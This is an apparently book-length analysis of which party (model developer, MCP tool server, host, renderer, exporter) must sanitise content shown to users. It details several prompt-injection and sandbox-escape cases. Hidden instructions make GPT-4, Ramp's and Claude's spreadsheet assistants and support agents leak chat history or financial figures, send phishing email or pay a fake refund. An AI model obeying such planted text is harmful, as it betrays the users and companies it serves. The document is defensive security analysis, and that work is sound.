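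An early study, *A New Era in LLM Security* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), shows how unreliable a refusal can be. GPT-4 in ChatGPT refused when the researchers asked it to write a Markdown image with an outside address. It wrote the image when they put the same request on a web page and had it read the page through a web plugin, an add-on that fetched websites. It also wrote the image when they disguised the request as a puzzle about joining pieces of text. The study attributes the refusal to instructions that OpenAI had given the model, so the researchers were testing a weaker barrier than training.

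ChatGPT's second barrier checked addresses before the browser loaded them. Wu and colleagues noticed that it approved any address that had already appeared in the conversation, so their web page made GPT-4 save the image's address in an online document and read the document back before displaying the image. The address led to the attacker's server and contained a link to a copy of the user's chat history. The attack worked with all eight web plugins they tried, but the study reports one result per plugin, not a success rate over repeated attempts. OpenAI was responsible for both the model and the host, and both barriers failed.

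Models have since become harder to manipulate. Gavish reports that training Gemini on new attacks has made those attacks succeed less often, without making the model less efficient at routine work. Google measures the success rate by simulating attacks on Gmail, Docs and other programs with a defence switched on and then off, but Gavish's article gives no figures. The nearest figures are from Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's TicketOracle trials, where the planted review failed in all 20 attempts against five of the seven models.

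Passing 20 trials cannot show that a model is safe. Even if the trials were independent, a model that failed 14% of the time would still pass all 20 in about one of every 20 sets of trials. Attackers can also try many times. If an attack succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, and a thousand employees' assistants each read the email once, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%, again assuming independent attempts.

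Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* advises developers, as David C does, to expect some injections to succeed. A model's developer can reduce how many succeed and publish the measured success rate, but the host's developer still has to stop the browser, browsing tool or chat program from sending the resulting request when an injection succeeds.

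## HTML that is meant to run

Suppose the customer asks the assistant to add a countdown to the birthday page and a menu where guests can choose a dish. Both need scripts, which a markup filter would remove, so the countdown would never change and the menu would do nothing. An encoder would show guests the page's code instead of running it. Of the four operations, only isolation protects the customer and keeps the page working.

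An assistant can get an interactive page from its model, as here, or from a tool server. Model Context Protocol (2026) gives the example of a tool that returns hundreds of rows from a database. If the host shows them as text, the user has to write another prompt to sort the rows or see only last week's, whereas an interactive page lets the user do either with a click. Whether the page comes from the model or a tool server, someone has to build the sandbox and someone has to decide what may pass in and out of it.

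### How a server's page reaches the chat window

MCP Apps is an optional extension of the Model Context Protocol that lets tool servers supply interactive pages. *SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025) proposed it on 21 November 2025, and it became official on 26 January 2026. The proposal drew on a community project called MCP-UI and on OpenAI's kit for building applications inside ChatGPT. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, the hosts that support it now include Claude, ChatGPT, VS Code and Cursor.

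Imagine a mail tool that uses the extension to show the customer's inbox as a table with sortable columns. The page gets to the screen in five steps:

1. The server declares the page in advance. It gives the page an address beginning with `ui://` and includes that address in the tool's description. The page is a template, with a layout and scripts but no emails.
2. The host fetches the template, possibly before the model has called the tool. The host's developer can have software review the HTML for malicious patterns and record a hash, a short fingerprint that would reveal later changes.
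3. The host renders the page in a sandboxed iframe. If the host is itself a web page, it must put a second frame in between, and that frame must come from a different web address.
4. The host sets a CSP for the page, based on a list of domains that the server supplies.
5. The page and the host exchange messages in a fixed format. The host sends the emails, and the page can ask the host to call a tool, open a link or add text to the conversation. The host can log each request and refuse it.

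In MCP-UI, a server returned a new page inside each tool result. Salomon and colleagues set that approach aside partly because it made pages hard to review. A host can review a template once, before anyone uses it, but that review doesn't cover the emails, which arrive later. If the template inserts subject lines as HTML, a script in one of them may run inside the frame. The script couldn't reach the chat window, but it could read the rest of the table and ask the host to call the server's other tools. By default, a page may call all of them, including one that sends email.

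The tool's developer therefore has to encode the subject lines. They wrote the page that displays the text, so they can't reply, as tool developers can elsewhere, that they don't know where it will appear.

The separate web address in the third step is essential because the specification requires web hosts to give the intermediate frame two permissions, one to run scripts and one to keep the identity of the address it came from. Together these are dangerous if the frame has the application's own address. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45303* describes this flaw in Open WebUI, an AI platform that organisations run on their own machines. Versions before 0.6.5 previewed HTML from the chat in a frame with both permissions, so the sandbox restricted very little and scripts in the preview could read the application's stored data. In MCP Apps the frame can safely keep its identity, because its separate address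 gives it no access to the host's data.

### What each side must do

The specification divides these duties much more precisely than MCP's general rule that servers must sanitise their outputs:

| Strength | Tool server | Host application |
|---|---|---|
| Must | Give the page a `ui://` address; supply valid HTML; return a meaningful ordinary result as well | Use a sandboxed iframe; build the CSP from the server's list and block all other domains; refuse calls to tools that the server has closed to pages |
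| Should | Check whether the host supports pages; offer a text-only alternative | Log each CSP; warn users when a page needs outside domains |
| May | Request the camera, microphone, location or permission to write to the clipboard | Restrict the domains further; refuse the requested permissions; ask the user to approve a page's messages |
| Listed without any of these words | Declare the domains that the page needs | Validate messages from the page; log its calls; review the HTML; warn users about suspicious content |

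Most of the server's duties concern form. The specification does not require the page to be harmless, and malicious HTML can be valid. That is reasonable, since a dishonest developer would ignore such a rule. The specification also need not require servers to declare domains, because the browser blocks any domain they leave out. Model Context Protocol's *CSP & CORS* tells developers to declare every address, including their own computer's during testing.

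The requirements for the host in the last row are weaker than they should be. The sandbox does not check messages, so the host's own code has to, but apart from the rule about closed tools, the specification only lists this as expected behaviour. Leaving HTML review optional is reasonable, because an attacker can disguise a malicious script as an ordinary one.

A page can send the host a message asking it to add text to the conversation as if the user had written it. The host should add the text, and may ask the user first. A hostile page could use this to give the model instructions in the user's name, even if its scripts never leave the sandbox.

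### A list of domains written by the server

The specification illustrates the list of domains with a weather page:

```json
"csp": {
  "connectDomains": ["https://api.openweathermap.org"],
  "resourceDomains": ["https://cdn.jsdelivr.net"]
}
```

The page may exchange data with a weather service and load files from jsDelivr, a public network that delivers open-source code. The host turns the list into a policy that includes these lines:

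```
script-src 'self' 'unsafe-inline' https://cdn.jsdelivr.net;
connect-src 'self' https://api.openweathermap.org;
img-src 'self' data: https://cdn.jsdelivr.net;
```

Here `'self'` means the frame's own address, and `'unsafe-inline'` permits scripts written into the page. A strict policy for an ordinary website would block those scripts, but this page needs them. If a server supplies no list, the host must block all outside connections, so a page whose developer forgets the list will break rather than leak data. The host may shorten the list but must not add to it.

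The policy only restricts the page to the listed domains, so it does not protect against a dishonest server developer. Such a developer can list their own domain, and a host that does only what the specification requires will let the page send data there.

This hardly matters for data the server already has. A malicious mail server can send the customer's emails anywhere from its own machine, where no browser policy applies. The list matters more for data the page collects in the browser, such as a password the customer types into it.

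Letting scripts contact only the domains that the developer listed is most useful when the developer is honest and a stranger's script gets in through a subject line, because the attacker probably controls none of those domains. However, the attacks on Copilot and Superhuman showed that an attacker may be able to use a permitted domain that belongs to someone else.

The list is also rather coarse, because a domain under `resourceDomains` becomes a permitted source of images, fonts, styles, media and scripts. A developer who only wants to show product photographs from a shop's server must also let the page run scripts from that server. The host may impose a stricter policy, but the list does not specify which kinds of file the page needs.

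Warning users is unlikely to solve this, because few could judge whether a page should contact `cdn.jsdelivr.net`. A list of approved domains that applies to every server would be better, and the specification permits hosts to keep one. A host's developer could let each deployer edit that list, so that a company's security staff would decide once, instead of each employee deciding in the middle of a task.

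Isolation also does not stop a page from showing a false login form. Salomon and colleagues advise hosts to mark clearly where a sandboxed page begins and ends, but their specification also lets the server request a page without a visible border. Eye Security tested fake login pages in the shared documents of AI assistants. Gemini displayed a warning that another person had created the content. The researchers thought this would make most people close the window, and they moved on to ChatGPT.

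### A message from the preview to the main page

According to *MCP Apps*, the Model Context Protocol's developer guide, a page cannot escape its sandbox, so a host can show it without completely trusting the server's author. Two flaws in ChatGPT in 2026 show how much this protection depends on the rest of the host. Both involved a feature that turns HTML in a conversation into a working page. These previews are not MCP Apps, because no server declares them, but OpenAI isolates them the same way, in a sandboxed frame on a separate address.

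*Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes how researchers at the security firm Parameter got from a preview into the main ChatGPT page. The preview could not read that page, as OpenAI intended. But browsers let frames send each other messages even when they can't read each other's content, and the receiver has to check who sent them.

The researchers put an ordinary interactive graph in the same conversation. To draw it, ChatGPT loaded a mathematics library called MathLive into the main page, where it listened for messages about its on-screen keyboard. The preview sent it a new keyboard layout that contained HTML, and MathLive inserted the HTML into the main page without checking the sender. Goyal found that the HTML passed through a function named `createHTML`, which looked like a filter but only marked the text as trusted, a mistake that Trusted Types would not catch.

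Browsers don't run script tags inserted in this way, so the researchers' HTML created another frame. It had no sandbox, and the browser treated it as part of ChatGPT. OpenAI's CSP blocked scripts written into the frame but allowed scripts from YouTube, and one YouTube service would return any text the caller chose as a script. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, notes that the policy allowed scripts from only a handful of domains, but one unsuitable domain was enough to bypass it.

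The attacker only had to share the conversation by its public link. In the most reliable version, the victim opened the link and clicked Preview once. In a later version, the preview opened by itself. The script could then do anything the victim could do on the site. In tests between separate accounts, it listed the victim's conversations, opened a private one and sent part of it to the researchers' server. Parameter reported no use of the flaw against real users, according to The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026).

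| Layer | What happened | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed preview | It kept the preview from reading the main page | OpenAI |
| Message listener | It accepted a keyboard layout from any frame | MathLive's maintainers wrote it; OpenAI loaded it |
| Insertion into the page | MathLive added the HTML unfiltered, including a frame without a sandbox | MathLive's maintainers wrote the code; OpenAI ran it in the signed-in page |
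| Content Security Policy | It allowed scripts from YouTube | OpenAI chose the domain; Google ran the service |

MathLive's maintainers made a mistake, since a listener that accepts HTML should check where the HTML comes from. The library's changelog shows that they had recently worked on the keyboard's message handling, changing it in April 2026 to fix a different fault in sandboxed frames. But they could not have known that ChatGPT would run strangers' code in a neighbouring frame. OpenAI knew about both features, and it alone had put them on the same page.

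Google's share of the responsibility is smaller. The Hacker News describes the YouTube step as a final workaround, because removing YouTube from the policy would still have let a preview put HTML into the main page. Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October 2026, and by 26 October OpenAI had repaired the earlier layer so that ChatGPT rejected the messages.

The case is also relevant to tool servers, because OpenAI's kit for ChatGPT Apps is built on MCP. In the researchers' first working version, the sender was a ChatGPT App they controlled, which the victim would have had to connect or use first. A page supplied by an outside developer could therefore have reached the same listener, even if OpenAI had carefully reviewed the list of domains.

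### Pop-ups and Lockdown Mode

The other flaw affected people who had turned on ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode for extra protection. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as an optional setting for users who will accept fewer features in return for stricter limits. It restricts or turns off live web access, images in answers, file downloads and network connections from Canvas, ChatGPT's workspace for documents and code. OpenAI offered it to enterprise customers first and began extending it to personal accounts in June 2026.

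The setting limits the outgoing requests that could carry stolen data to an attacker, according to OpenAI's help page, quoted by Willison (2026) in *OpenAI Help*. If it covers every way of making a request, it closes the channel used in the image leaks, but it does not try to stop prompt injection.

Researchers at the security company Check Point found a way around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). The sandbox allowed previews to open pop-up windows outside it. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by intercepting a preview's attempts to open a window. The researchers' page created another frame inside itself, which had a fresh copy of the browser's function for opening windows, and OpenAI's code did not intercept that copy. Neither the sandbox nor Lockdown Mode restricted the resulting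 pop-up.

An attacker could start this attack with a crafted prompt, a customised version of ChatGPT or a shared chat. In the desktop application, data could leave without a click. The attacker also controlled the pop-up's content and could use it to show a fake ChatGPT update that persuaded the user to install malware. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, and the details became public in November.

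The failure was in the sandbox's permissions, which were OpenAI's responsibility alone. OpenAI had left the permission in place and relied on its own code to stop a preview from using it. The browser denies every frame inside a sandbox any permission the sandbox lacks, so if OpenAI had withheld this one, the researchers would have gained nothing by creating another frame.

A sandboxed page may have good reason to open a link, so MCP Apps lets it send the host a request to open an address, which the host can refuse. A host that uses these requests doesn't need to allow pop-ups. But the specification lists only the permissions a web host must grant, not those it must withhold, so a host could let pop-ups escape the sandbox and still claim to follow the specification.

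Check Point told The Hacker News that the two flaws were different vulnerabilities in the same component. Parameter reported its flaw exactly a month after OpenAI fixed Check Point's, so the first repair did not lead OpenAI to find the second problem. The researchers used a listener and a permission that OpenAI had left available to the preview, and did not break the browser's separation between addresses in either case.

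### Code that the host did not write

A host's developer could object that this arrangement is unfair, because they have to answer for what the inbox page, the mathematics library and YouTube's service do in the chat window, though they wrote none of them. A server's developer can write a careless page, list far too many domains and leave every host to deal with the consequences. A host's staff also cannot read every page, because there are clearly too many developers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* reports over 400 million downloads of MCP's development kits a month, though that figure greatly overstates the number of developers.

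Only the host can isolate the pages it displays. Isolation has to work when the page's author is hostile, so it can't depend on the author's help, and the host has no reason to trust a sandbox that a server builds for its own page. MathLive's maintainers can correct their listener, but only OpenAI can install the corrected version in ChatGPT or keep a library with such a listener out of the signed-in page, for instance by drawing graphs in a separate, isolated frame. Both ChatGPT flaws ended when OpenAI changed ChatGPT.

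This reply makes the host responsible for the sandbox and for everything in the page around it, including borrowed code, but not for carelessness inside the sandbox. The host can't tell from outside whether the inbox page encodes its subject lines, or whether it needs permission to call the tool that sends email. The server's developer can settle both in a few lines of code, and can keep the list of domains short.

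Hosts can also choose not to support MCP Apps, which is an optional extension. A server that offers a page must also return a meaningful ordinary result, so if a small company can't maintain a separate web address and a strict policy, it can leave the extension out and its customers will still see their inbox, without the sortable columns.

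## Documents, spreadsheets and outgoing email

The customer may want to export an answer from the chat, perhaps as a PDF for an insurer, a spreadsheet for an accountant or an email to the shop. In the chat, the host's developer normally chooses the renderer, and the customer sees the answer at once. An exported document may first pass through a renderer on a company's server, next to machines that outsiders cannot reach. The accountant, who has never used the assistant, may open the file months later in a program that the host's developer did not choose, and may not know that a model wrote part of it.

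### How a PDF converter reaches internal machines

Many applications make a PDF by writing an HTML page and passing it to a converter. Some converters are libraries with their own HTML parser, while others use a headless browser, which runs without a window. Stratascale (2026) describes a module that saves the HTML in a temporary file and passes the filename to headless Chromium. MailAtlas, a program that lets agents store and export email, also uses Chrome or Chromium to turn saved messages into PDFs, according to MailAtlas' *Security and Privacy*.

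Like a browser, a converter usually fetches the images, fonts and stylesheets that a page refers to. But its requests come from the company's server, so a stranger's HTML may make that server contact payroll systems and administration pages behind the firewall. This is server-side request forgery (SSRF), the flaw in the TicketOracle trials, but here an image tag is enough to cause it. A common target is `169.254.169.254`, an address where a machine rented from a large cloud provider can look up information about itself, sometimes including temporary credentials. The page may also refer to a file on the server's disk, and a badly configured converter will copy it into the PDF.

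PT Swarm's *Blind trust* examines seven converter libraries and reports 13 vulnerabilities and six possible misconfigurations. One flaw in TCPDF, a PHP library, let a stranger's HTML pull another user's private picture into the document. The maintainers first blocked any path containing the characters for "parent folder", but the library checked the path before decoding it, so an attacker could bypass the check by encoding those characters. The maintainers made a second fix in April 2025.

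PT Swarm also demonstrated seven risky behaviours that the libraries' maintainers intended. Maintainers have a reason to leave fetching switched on, because a library that never loaded images could not put a logo on an invoice. The application's developer then has to decide what the library may fetch.

### Two repairs to a research assistant

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2610* (2026) records a flaw in local-deep-research, an AI research assistant that can export its reports as PDFs. The application used the user's question as the document's title and inserted it into the HTML without encoding it. A question that closed the title tag and added an image tag could make the converter, WeasyPrint, request any address. The application had code to reject internal addresses, but WeasyPrint's requests never went through it.

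The maintainers first fixed the application in March 2026 by encoding the title and other descriptive fields. In a second fix in April, they made WeasyPrint run each address through the existing check before fetching it. The check blocks the cloud address above, private networks, the server itself and any address that doesn't use `http` or `https`, including local files. If it blocks an image, WeasyPrint leaves the image out and finishes the PDF.

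The first repair protected the title but could not protect the body of the report, which needs its formatting and may contain addresses the model copied from hostile web pages. The second repair also covers those addresses because it applies to every request the converter makes.

OSV rates the flaw as medium severity. An attacker needed an account and could not read other users' research. The published demonstration shows WeasyPrint sending the request but does not show credentials appearing in the PDF. Corgea's *Open WebUI vulnerable to blind server side request forgery (SSRF)* describes a similar result from a test of Open WebUI's PDF export. The server requested the tester's image, but the tester found no way to read replies from internal machines. An attacker could still measure response times to learn which machines exist. Open WebUI's developers fixed this in their own code by encoding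 the title, the messages and other fields before conversion.

According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68616* (2026), WeasyPrint versions before 68.0 followed redirects without submitting the new address to the developer's check, so a permitted public address could lead the converter to an internal one. The research assistant's April repair approves an address and then passes it to WeasyPrint's standard fetching code, so a redirect could have bypassed the repair in those older versions. Only WeasyPrint's maintainers could fix this for everyone, but they could not decide which addresses a particular application should permit.

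Developers can also embed the images in the HTML and switch off network access altogether. With a headless browser, they can turn off scripts too, since a script could write an internal server's reply into the page before the browser prints it. A deployer can run the converter on a machine with no route to the internal network, which helps even if the address check has a flaw. MailAtlas advises users to review a PDF before sharing it, which may catch private content, but the converter has already made its requests by then.

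### Cells that calculate

Applications often export tables as CSV, a plain text format with one row per line and a comma between values. CSV cannot mark a value as text or as a formula, so the spreadsheet program determines which it is on opening the file. OWASP's *CSV Injection* lists six characters that should not begin a cell: the equals sign, plus, minus, the at sign, the tab and the carriage return.

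An Excel formula can put the contents of other cells into a web address and then request that address. A stranger who types such a formula into an order form may receive figures from the spreadsheet when an accountant opens the exported orders. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-11576* describes this kind of flaw in an AI chatbot plugin for WordPress. Visitors could chat without an account, and the plugin exported their messages to a CSV file without making formulas harmless.

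In *Comma Separated Vulnerabilities*, Karl, Bettels and colleagues (2025) compared nine spreadsheet programs. Formulas in Excel, LibreOffice and OpenOffice could send web requests, and in desktop Excel on Windows a formula could also run a command on the computer. They found neither behaviour in Google Sheets, Apple Numbers and three others. However, PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* lists Google Sheets functions that fetch outside addresses, so the exporter's developer should not treat Google Sheets as safe.

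Karl and colleagues also searched for the flaw in open-source applications. Eight of the 45 they could analyse had risky code, and they found that four of these would let an ordinary user attack someone with more privileges in a realistic situation. The four CSV libraries they examined had no protection against formulas, which left each application's developer to add it.

### What escaping does to honest data

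OWASP suggests putting an apostrophe at the start of each value, doubling any quotation marks inside it and enclosing the whole value in quotation marks. Its example begins with this input:

```
=1+2";=1+2
```

The exporter writes this instead:

```
"'=1+2"";=1+2"
```

The apostrophe makes the spreadsheet program treat the value as text. The quotation marks keep the second `=1+2` from starting a new cell in programs that separate values with semicolons.

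Many honest values start with the same characters as formulas:

| Value | After adding the apostrophe |
|---|---|
| `-20.00`, a refund | The program stores it as text and leaves it out when it adds up the column |
| `+44 20 7946 0018`, a telephone number | Another program that imports the file receives an apostrophe in front of the number |
| `@anna`, a user name | It no longer matches the name in a list of accounts |

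With a payment of 50 and a refund of 20, the accountant's total would be 50 instead of 30. An exporter can avoid this error by leaving plain numbers unchanged, since a value like `-20.00` cannot send data anywhere. Telephone numbers and user names need a decision for each column.

Y-Security's *Testing for CSV Injection* (2026) warns that the protection may also fail after someone saves the file in Excel and reopens it, because Excel can drop the apostrophe. The guide concludes that no method of cleaning CSV is safe for every spreadsheet program and every other program that might read the file. Symfony's *CVE-2021-41270* explains that the PHP framework's developers put a tab before risky values until OWASP added the tab itself to its list of dangerous characters, and then switched to an apostrophe.

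Excel's own file format avoids much of this trouble, because an exporter can mark each cell as text. But many businesses export CSV because almost any program can read it.

### Should the exporter or the spreadsheet program fix it?

Google's *CSV formula injection* extends the argument for sanitising in the renderer to spreadsheets. CSV files are plain text, and only some programs evaluate formulas in them, so Google wants those programs to handle the risk when they open a file. It doesn't accept reports of formulas in its own exports as bugs.

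MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, takes the opposite view. It places the weakness in the export feature in *CWE-1236*. MITRE rates escaping as moderately effective and admits that there is no perfect solution. It rates protection in the spreadsheet program as only "limited", because such protection often depends on users opening files safely. Excel warns about untrusted content, but Karl and colleagues consider such warnings unclear, and a user may ignore one if the file comes from the company's own website.

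Years ago, two developers argued on Mozilla's bug tracker about who is responsible for formula injection. One called it a problem in Excel. The other compared it to cross-site scripting, where nobody blames the browser for supporting scripts, and said the website is at fault for putting a stranger's active content next to sensitive information.

The comparison with cross-site scripting is convincing because a spreadsheet program cannot distinguish a formula a colleague wrote from text beginning with an equals sign that a customer typed into a name field, while the exporter usually can. Google's point about destinations still has merit, since escaping damages a file that another program will import. An application could offer an escaped export for people to open and an unescaped one for programs to import, and ask the user which they need.

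In November 2026, CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listed 462 vulnerability records in MITRE's category. The count doesn't settle who is responsible, because MITRE defined the category as a fault in the exporter. Some maintainers reject the label. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* marks a record about phpLDAPadmin, a tool for managing user directories, as disputed because the tool's maintainer will not change the export. A record from August 2026 instead attributes the fault to a library, exceljs, which wrote unescaped cells. One application may also need more than one repair. GitLab describes a budgeting program with two CSV exporters, each of which had to be fixed separately.

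### When the assistant writes the formula

Escaping does not help when the user wants formulas. Ramp, a financial software company, has an AI assistant that edits spreadsheets. PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* describes an attack in which a user imports growth statistics from outside and asks the assistant to compare them with a confidential financial model. Instructions hidden in white text make the assistant collect the confidential figures and insert a formula that loads an image from the attacker's URL, with the figures added to the end of the URL. The spreadsheet sends the request without the user's approval.

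PromptArmor reported the flaw on 19 February 2026, and Ramp fixed its product on 16 March. Ramp supplied both the assistant and the spreadsheet, so it could not refer the problem to another company.

In Claude for Excel, Anthropic's assistant writes the formula and Microsoft's program calculates it. PromptArmor found nearly the same leak there. The assistant asked for approval, but its request did not show the formula. Anthropic changed its own add-in, which now displays a red warning with the full formula whenever a formula could contact an outside address. PromptArmor argues that Excel's older protections would have done little to stop the attack, because they check for macros (small programs stored in a workbook) and files from the internet, whereas the attack started with ordinary text in a cell.

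The warning protects the person using the assistant. If that person approves the formula and sends the workbook to a colleague, the colleague's copy of Excel may also contact the address, and the colleague will not have seen the warning.

### Phishing from the company's own address

An application that sends email usually inserts text into an HTML template with the company's logo and sends it from the company's address. The receiving mail service can check that the message came from the company's servers, but this check does not cover the wording, so a stranger who controls part of the text gains the company's credibility.

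Kovacs, in *Robinhood Vulnerability Exploited for Phishing Attacks*, describes a case from April 2026 that involved no model. Attackers opened accounts at Robinhood, an investment platform, with variants of existing customers' Gmail addresses. Gmail ignores dots in an address, but Robinhood treated each variant as a different person. The attackers entered HTML with phishing links as their device name. Robinhood then sent the real customers its usual recent-login notice with the links inside, and the emails passed every authentication check.

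Chat software that emails transcripts can fail to sanitise them. *Stored Cross-Site Scripting (XSS) in Oct8ne Chatbot* (2025), a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that an attacker could put a script into a transcript sent by a chatbot for online shops. The chatbot's developers fixed the flaw. INCIBE's *HTML injection in NICE Chat* (2026) describes customer service software that copied HTML from the first and last name fields into emailed transcripts. INCIBE knew of no fix when it published that notice in February.

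Encoding the inserted text would stop these attacks, and many template libraries do it by default. If the model's headings and links have to keep their formatting, the application needs to filter the finished HTML instead.

An attacker may not need any HTML to make a chatbot send a phishing email. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) explains that many chatbots will email a copy of the conversation. One chatbot also let customers continue the conversation by email, and identified them by the sender's address without checking it properly. De Ceukelaire forged a message from the victim with a simple prompt, and the chatbot sent the victim a phishing email from the company's support address.

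A phishing message can consist of ordinary sentences and a web address, which encoding leaves intact. The company therefore has to verify who is writing to the chatbot and limit what the chatbot may send and to whom. Verification can fail even when the company authenticates incoming email. In one attack, an email had two sender addresses. The authentication software checked the first, which belonged to the attacker, while the agent looked up the account for the second, which belonged to the victim. The agent then sent the victim's data to an address the attacker had put in a separate header.

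A company may ask an employee to approve each reply, but the employee and the agent may be reading different messages. An email can contain an HTML version and a plain text version, and the two don't have to match. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe an email whose HTML shows a normal password reset request while the plain text contains instructions for the agent. A tool that returns plain text by default, as Google's Gmail server does, gives the agent the version that the employee doesn't see. The support console should therefore show the employee the text that the agent read.

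Some consoles can also mislead the employee by displaying quoted lines in an email as earlier messages in the conversation. An attacker can type a quotation in which the support team appears to have approved a refund, and the console will show it as the team's own message. In Ayoub and De Ceukelaire's example, the agent took this for an internal approval and paid out $4,200.

### When the recipient's program comes last

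The three destinations divide the work differently:

| Destination | Generating application | Conversion or template library | Recipient's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | Encode short fields and limit what the converter may fetch | Apply those limits to redirects and local files too | Show where links lead; the HTML is already gone |
| CSV | Escape strangers' text or export typed cells | Offer escaping, preferably by default | Ask before a formula contacts an outside address |
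| Email | Encode or filter inserted text, and control recipients and wording | Encode inserted text by default | Filter scripts and block remote images |

Making the renderer responsible works for PDFs if "renderer" means the HTML-to-PDF converter. The application's developer chooses and can restrict the converter, and the insurer's PDF viewer never receives the dangerous HTML.

The rule works less well for email. A mail program has to filter scripts anyway, because some senders are dishonest. But Robinhood's software held the phishing links in a device-name field, where a link is plainly out of place, while the customer's mail program received only a finished page from a genuine sender. Vulnerability records also attribute flaws to senders. For example, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10729* (2026) attributes an HTML flaw in notification emails to Canarytokens, the security tool that sends them, although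 any script would run only in the recipient's mail program.

Senders cannot repair what they have already sent. If an exporter starts escaping formulas today, the CSV files already in an accountant's archive remain dangerous, and only a change to the accountant's spreadsheet program could make them safe to open.

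## Sharing the duty between several parties

PDFs, spreadsheets and emails pass through several companies' code before anyone reads them, and most of those companies could prevent some of the harm. This suggests a third position, that every party should do its part. Doing so could mean that every party runs the same check, in the hope that one will catch what another misses, or that each has its own task, which the others know about.

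### Repeating the same check

A second filter helps only if it catches items the first one misses. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool server and a host each run a filter that misses 5% of unsafe items. If the two filters fail independently, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of unsafe items get through both. But if both developers installed the same library, the filters miss the same items, and 5% still get through.

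Suppose each developer skips sanitising 30% of the time because they trust the other to do it. Each then lets through everything in the skipped 30% and 5% of the rest, which is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 33.5%. Even if the filters are independent, the two together let through 0.335 × 0.335, or about 11%.

| Arrangement | Unsafe items that get through |
|---|---|
| One party that always filters | 5% |
| Two parties that always filter, with independent failures | 0.25% |
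| Two parties that always filter, with the same library | 5% |
| Two parties that each skip 30% of the time, with independent failures | about 11% |
| Two parties that each skip 30% of the time, with the same library | about 14% |

With these numbers, two independent filters beat one reliable party only if each developer skips less than about 18% of the time, and two copies of one library never do. But the comparison favours the single party because it assumes that a developer with a clear duty never forgets it. The developers of a Drupal module had a working filter and still failed to send a report through it. A single party that forgot more than about 6.5% of the time would do worse than the two careless developers.

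In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency warns about systems in which one agent assumes that another's output is valid without checking it.

It is also hard to make two filters fail independently when an attacker can look for items that both miss. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, other companies and several universities, points to attacks on systems where a second model guards the first. Attackers worked out how to defeat each model separately, then combined the two methods to get past both.

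### Text that two parties encode

Running a markup filter twice usually does no harm, because the second pass finds nothing to remove. Encoding is different. Twilio's *How to prevent email HTML injection in C# and .NET* describes a newsletter form whose developer encodes each subscriber's name before putting it into a welcome email. Twilio's mailing service, SendGrid, can encode such values as well. If both do it to a subscriber called "Smith & Sons", the name changes like this:

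| Stage | Text in the HTML | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| After the first encoder | `Smith &amp; Sons` | Smith & Sons |
| After the second encoder | `Smith &amp;amp; Sons` | `Smith &amp; Sons` |

If both developers respond to complaints by switching off their own encoder, the stray symbols disappear and so does the protection.

In its guide *Security for AI agents*, Nylas, which sells a mail API, tells developers to "strip or escape" HTML before passing an email to a model. The choice matters to the renderer's developer because stripped text still needs encoding later, while escaped text will show stray symbols if the renderer encodes it again.

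A later step can also undo an earlier one, as when an application filters Markdown and then converts it to HTML. A model can undo encoding if it reads `&lt;` as an angle bracket and writes a real one in its summary. Only the party that inserts the text into its destination should therefore encode it.

Web frameworks can enforce this within a single program. React, a popular library for building web pages, encodes ordinary text automatically. Kim explains that a developer who wants to insert HTML must wrap it in an object with a field named `__html` and pass that object to a property called `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`. An ordinary string therefore can't become HTML by accident, and a reviewer can search the code for the property's name.

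A stricter design gives filtered HTML its own data type, which only the filter can create. The page template encodes every ordinary string and leaves values of this type unchanged, so nobody has to guess whether the text has already been filtered. Trusted Types apply a similar rule in the browser, though in the ChatGPT case the function that marked text as trusted did not filter it. The type is also lost when the program sends the value to another company as JSON or puts it into a prompt, so companies need another way to tell each other whether text has been filtered.

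### A different task at each hop

Giving each party its own task avoids much of this trouble. *Why MCP security is different*, by the security consultant Christian Schneider, proposes four layers of defence for systems that use MCP: sandboxing, authorisation, checks on tool descriptions, and monitoring. A sandbox can keep a hijacked program away from private files, but it won't stop a model from sending data through a channel it has permission to use, so another layer has to detect that.

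For content on its way to a screen, the division could work as a contract at each hop, which states what one party hands over and what the next party must do with it:

| Party | Task | What the next party can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Tool server | Label the content's origin and format, and return a safe version unless someone asks for the original | It knows that a stranger wrote the text, and whether the text is HTML |
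| Host application | Keep the label, apply it to the model's answer, and control which addresses the browser may contact | The answer arrives marked as untrusted, and nothing loads from unknown sites |
| Renderer | Encode text, filter formatted content, and isolate pages that are meant to run | The reader sees content that cannot act on their data |
| Deployer | Choose the tool servers, the permitted sites and how much outside content the assistant may read | The host has settings to enforce |

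Each party already has the information its task requires, so the mail server's developer doesn't need to know about spreadsheets, and the renderer's developer doesn't need to know who sent the email.

Parts of this contract already exist. WebMCP, an experimental Chrome feature, lets a website offer tools to an agent in the browser, and Google has published a guide for each side. Chrome for Developers (2026) asks website developers to consider adding a marker named `untrustedContentHint` to any tool that returns outside content, such as customer reviews. In the companion guide, Chrome for Developers (2026) tells agent developers to set that content apart in the prompt, restrict which sites the agent may interact with and ask the user to confirm actions. The agent's special treatment of outside content depends on this marker, so "consider adding" is weak wording.

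A tool can also return separate versions of its output for the model and the screen. Google's Gmail server keeps plain text and HTML in different fields. Drupal's *Add MCP tool annotations to tool definitions* proposes a separate channel for formatted results meant for the user, but a maintainer has not yet approved it.

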